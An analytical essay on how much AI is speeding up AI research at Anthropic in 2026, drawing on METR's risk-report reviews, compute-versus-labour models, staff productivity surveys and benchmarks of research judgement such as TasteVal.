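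METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, the public version of which put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. The central estimate in the private version was just below two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, and finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

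### How much of the work AI must speed up

If AI doubles the overall pace of progress, it has to speed up researchers by more than that, because capability also depends on training compute. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates the required speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). If compute and algorithms used to contribute equally and compute is still growing at the same rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it.

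Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, and only labour speeds up, then a two- to threefold increase in algorithmic progress requires the square of that increase in labour, or four- to ninefold. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra thinks the necessary speed-up in labour might be about tenfold after several months at the new pace.

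By Amdahl's law, if AI made three quarters of researchers' work instantaneous, the whole would go only four times faster. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over or greatly accelerate at least 90 percent of the work, and coding alone is unlikely to make up that much of the job. So if Cotra's estimate is right, AI must already help with most kinds of research work at Anthropic. Researchers can partly get around this limit by dropping slow tasks and doing more of what AI does quickly.

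The weak point in this argument is the assumption that experimental compute kept to its old growth path. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute for training runs, which is a different quantity. In the model that Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to

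labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If labour alone were to speed up software progress 2.5-fold, it would have to increase about 5.3-fold, and AI would have to speed up at least 81 percent of the work. If research compute also grew to 2.5 times its previous trend, labour would need to increase only 2.5-fold, and the minimum share of the work would fall to 60 percent. After allowing for extra compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

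Both estimates could be useful because they measure different things. Tadepalli's lower share measures AI's direct contribution to research. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, the chips are also an effect of better AI, but an indirect one, through investment. A forecast needs to include this indirect effect but shouldn't count it as research skill, since it stops when money or chips run out.

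### What Anthropic has measured

Anthropic's internal data show large gains in some parts of research and small ones in others. The company says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code and not their value.

Anthropic asks each model it releases to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns against reading these numbers as speed-ups of real training, since they depend on how inefficient the starting program is. In the NanoGPT speedrun, where people had already removed most of the waste, the best agents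 gained only about 1.5 percent.

Progress in judgement has been slower. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed several models the earlier part of each session and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then compared each model's idea with the researcher's. The idea from Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, was judged better 51 percent of the time, and the idea from Mythos Preview 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

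These were moments when the researcher was known to have gone wrong. On another 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time. A model like this could give a stuck researcher a useful second opinion, but it would often make things worse if it replaced a good researcher's choices. The models' gains of 13 percentage points here and 17-fold on the speed test are on different scales, so a ratio between them would be meaningless. Still, Anthropic says that large gaps remain when Claude chooses goals in either engineering or research.

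Staff surveys suggest a much larger overall effect. Cunningham and colleagues take their fourfold figure from a survey of 130 employees across Anthropic's research teams. Anthropic asked them how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, on projects they would have done anyway. The LessWrong user wunan quotes an earlier survey about Opus 4.5. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* describes METR's survey of 349 technical workers, and Cunningham and colleagues summarise the answers. Cotra mentions informal reports from Anthropic's staff in autumn 2026.

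| Period | Respondents | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Heavy users of AI at Anthropic | Median 2-fold, mean above 3-fold |
| February to April 2026 | 349 technical workers | 1.4- to 2-fold |
| March 2026 | 130 Anthropic research staff | Median 4-fold |
| Autumn 2026 | Anthropic staff, informally | About 12-fold |

The upward trend is more informative than any single number. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the fourfold figure would mean Anthropic would do just as well with no AI and staff who worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings, reading and thinking. Redwood Research considers this very unlikely. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, because of its small sample, its wording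 and people's difficulty judging their own speed-up.

None of these surveys shows whether AI helps some fields of AI research more than others. Anthropic could show this fairly easily by publishing the answers separately for pre-training, post-training and infrastructure teams. A threefold difference between teams would be hard to explain by respondents' exaggeration alone.

### Choosing which experiments to run

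A better test of judgement separates it from coding, as *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) does with eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model chooses the experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent runs the experiments. Compared with the best result on each task from a group of 24 human experts, Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently. This efficiency has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025.

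This result bears on the disagreement over compute bottlenecks because, if experiments limit research, an AI that learns as much from 43 experiments as an expert does from 100 partly makes up for a shortage of chips. With Ho and Whitfill's elasticity of two thirds, using experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently would raise research effort by about 75 percent. The actual gain depends on how closely the eight tasks resemble a company's real research, where experiments can take weeks and a full-scale result may contradict a small one.

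An overall figure of 2.3 also doesn't show that the advantage is similar on every task. A 4.6-fold advantage on four tasks and a 1.15-fold advantage on the others could produce the same figure, if it is a geometric mean. The spread between tasks is as informative about transfer as the average.

Other tests cover a different part of judgement, deciding whether a project is worthwhile before it starts. In *TastyBench*, an early-stage test, models had to predict from summaries which papers would gain citations faster. Leading models at the time did badly, although *TastyBench* itself suggests that citations may be a poor measure of a paper's value. In Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, models instead have to pick which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. It contains 92 comparisons, and human researchers agree with its answers about 77 percent of the time.

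That level of agreement helps explain why judgement about whole projects could improve more slowly. A kernel's running time is a nearly perfect training signal, while human opinions about proposals are wrong or disputed in perhaps a quarter of cases. The choices in *TasteVal* fall in between, because each experiment soon produces a result that shows whether it was worth running. This suggests that AI's research skill extends well beyond coding but improves fastest where feedback arrives quickly.

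Tests run outside the AI companies also show uneven progress. Ai2 (2026), a nonprofit research institute, tests agents on scientific work with its AstaBench benchmark. Over the year to spring 2026, the best scores rose substantially in coding and in complete research projects, but only moderately in data analysis and in understanding the literature. GPT-5.5 led in coding, data analysis and literature but still struggled with the hardest complete projects, so being good at each component evidently doesn't guarantee being good at the whole project.

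### Transfer or parallel investment

Scores for many kinds of AI research have risen together since 2024. One explanation is that a general improvement, such as better reasoning, helps with all of them. The other is that companies have invested in all of them at once, for example by building practice environments for coding, kernels and data analysis in the same year. Each skill would then improve because of its own training, with no transfer between them.

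*METR Time Horizons* finds that the length of tasks AI can complete has recently grown about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and links the change to rapidly rising spending on reinforcement learning. It expects growth to slow once this training takes up a sizeable share of compute. Reinforcement learning could have taught models general habits, such as checking their work, or many separate skills. Time horizons would have grown in much the same way in either case, so the timing of these gains doesn't settle whether a more capable model speeds up all AI research.

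Anthropic has attributed an earlier jump in its models' capability to human research. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests another possible cause for the jump that came with Mythos Preview: Anthropic may have trained an unusually large model, in which case progress would have slowed again afterwards. METR later found that training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. That makes model size less likely to explain the whole year's progress, but it could still explain part of the jump in Mythos Preview.

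A combined index such as the ECI can't settle the question either. It summarises how models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and parallel investment could produce that pattern.

Developers could separate the two explanations with a fairly simple experiment. They would make four copies of one pre-trained model. One copy would get extra training on writing kernels, one on filtering data, one on both and one on neither, with equal compute for each. Suppose kernel training raised the kernel score by 20 points and the data score by 5, while direct training on data raised the data score by 20. Transfer from kernels to data would then be a quarter as strong as direct training. If kernel training didn't raise the data score at all, past models that improved at both skills together would have done so because of parallel investment.

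The same design would work for chip layout, choosing experiments and other research skills, and a company could afford it with small models. *Hyperagents* compared transferred and untrained meta agents in a similar way, but changed only the scaffold. To find out whether pre-training improves research skills more evenly than post-training does, developers would also have to compare base models of several sizes before any specialised training. If the larger base models were better at every kind of research, including kinds for which nobody had built a practice environment, that would be strong evidence for a general ability that transfers, because parallel investment in post-training could not explain the improvement.
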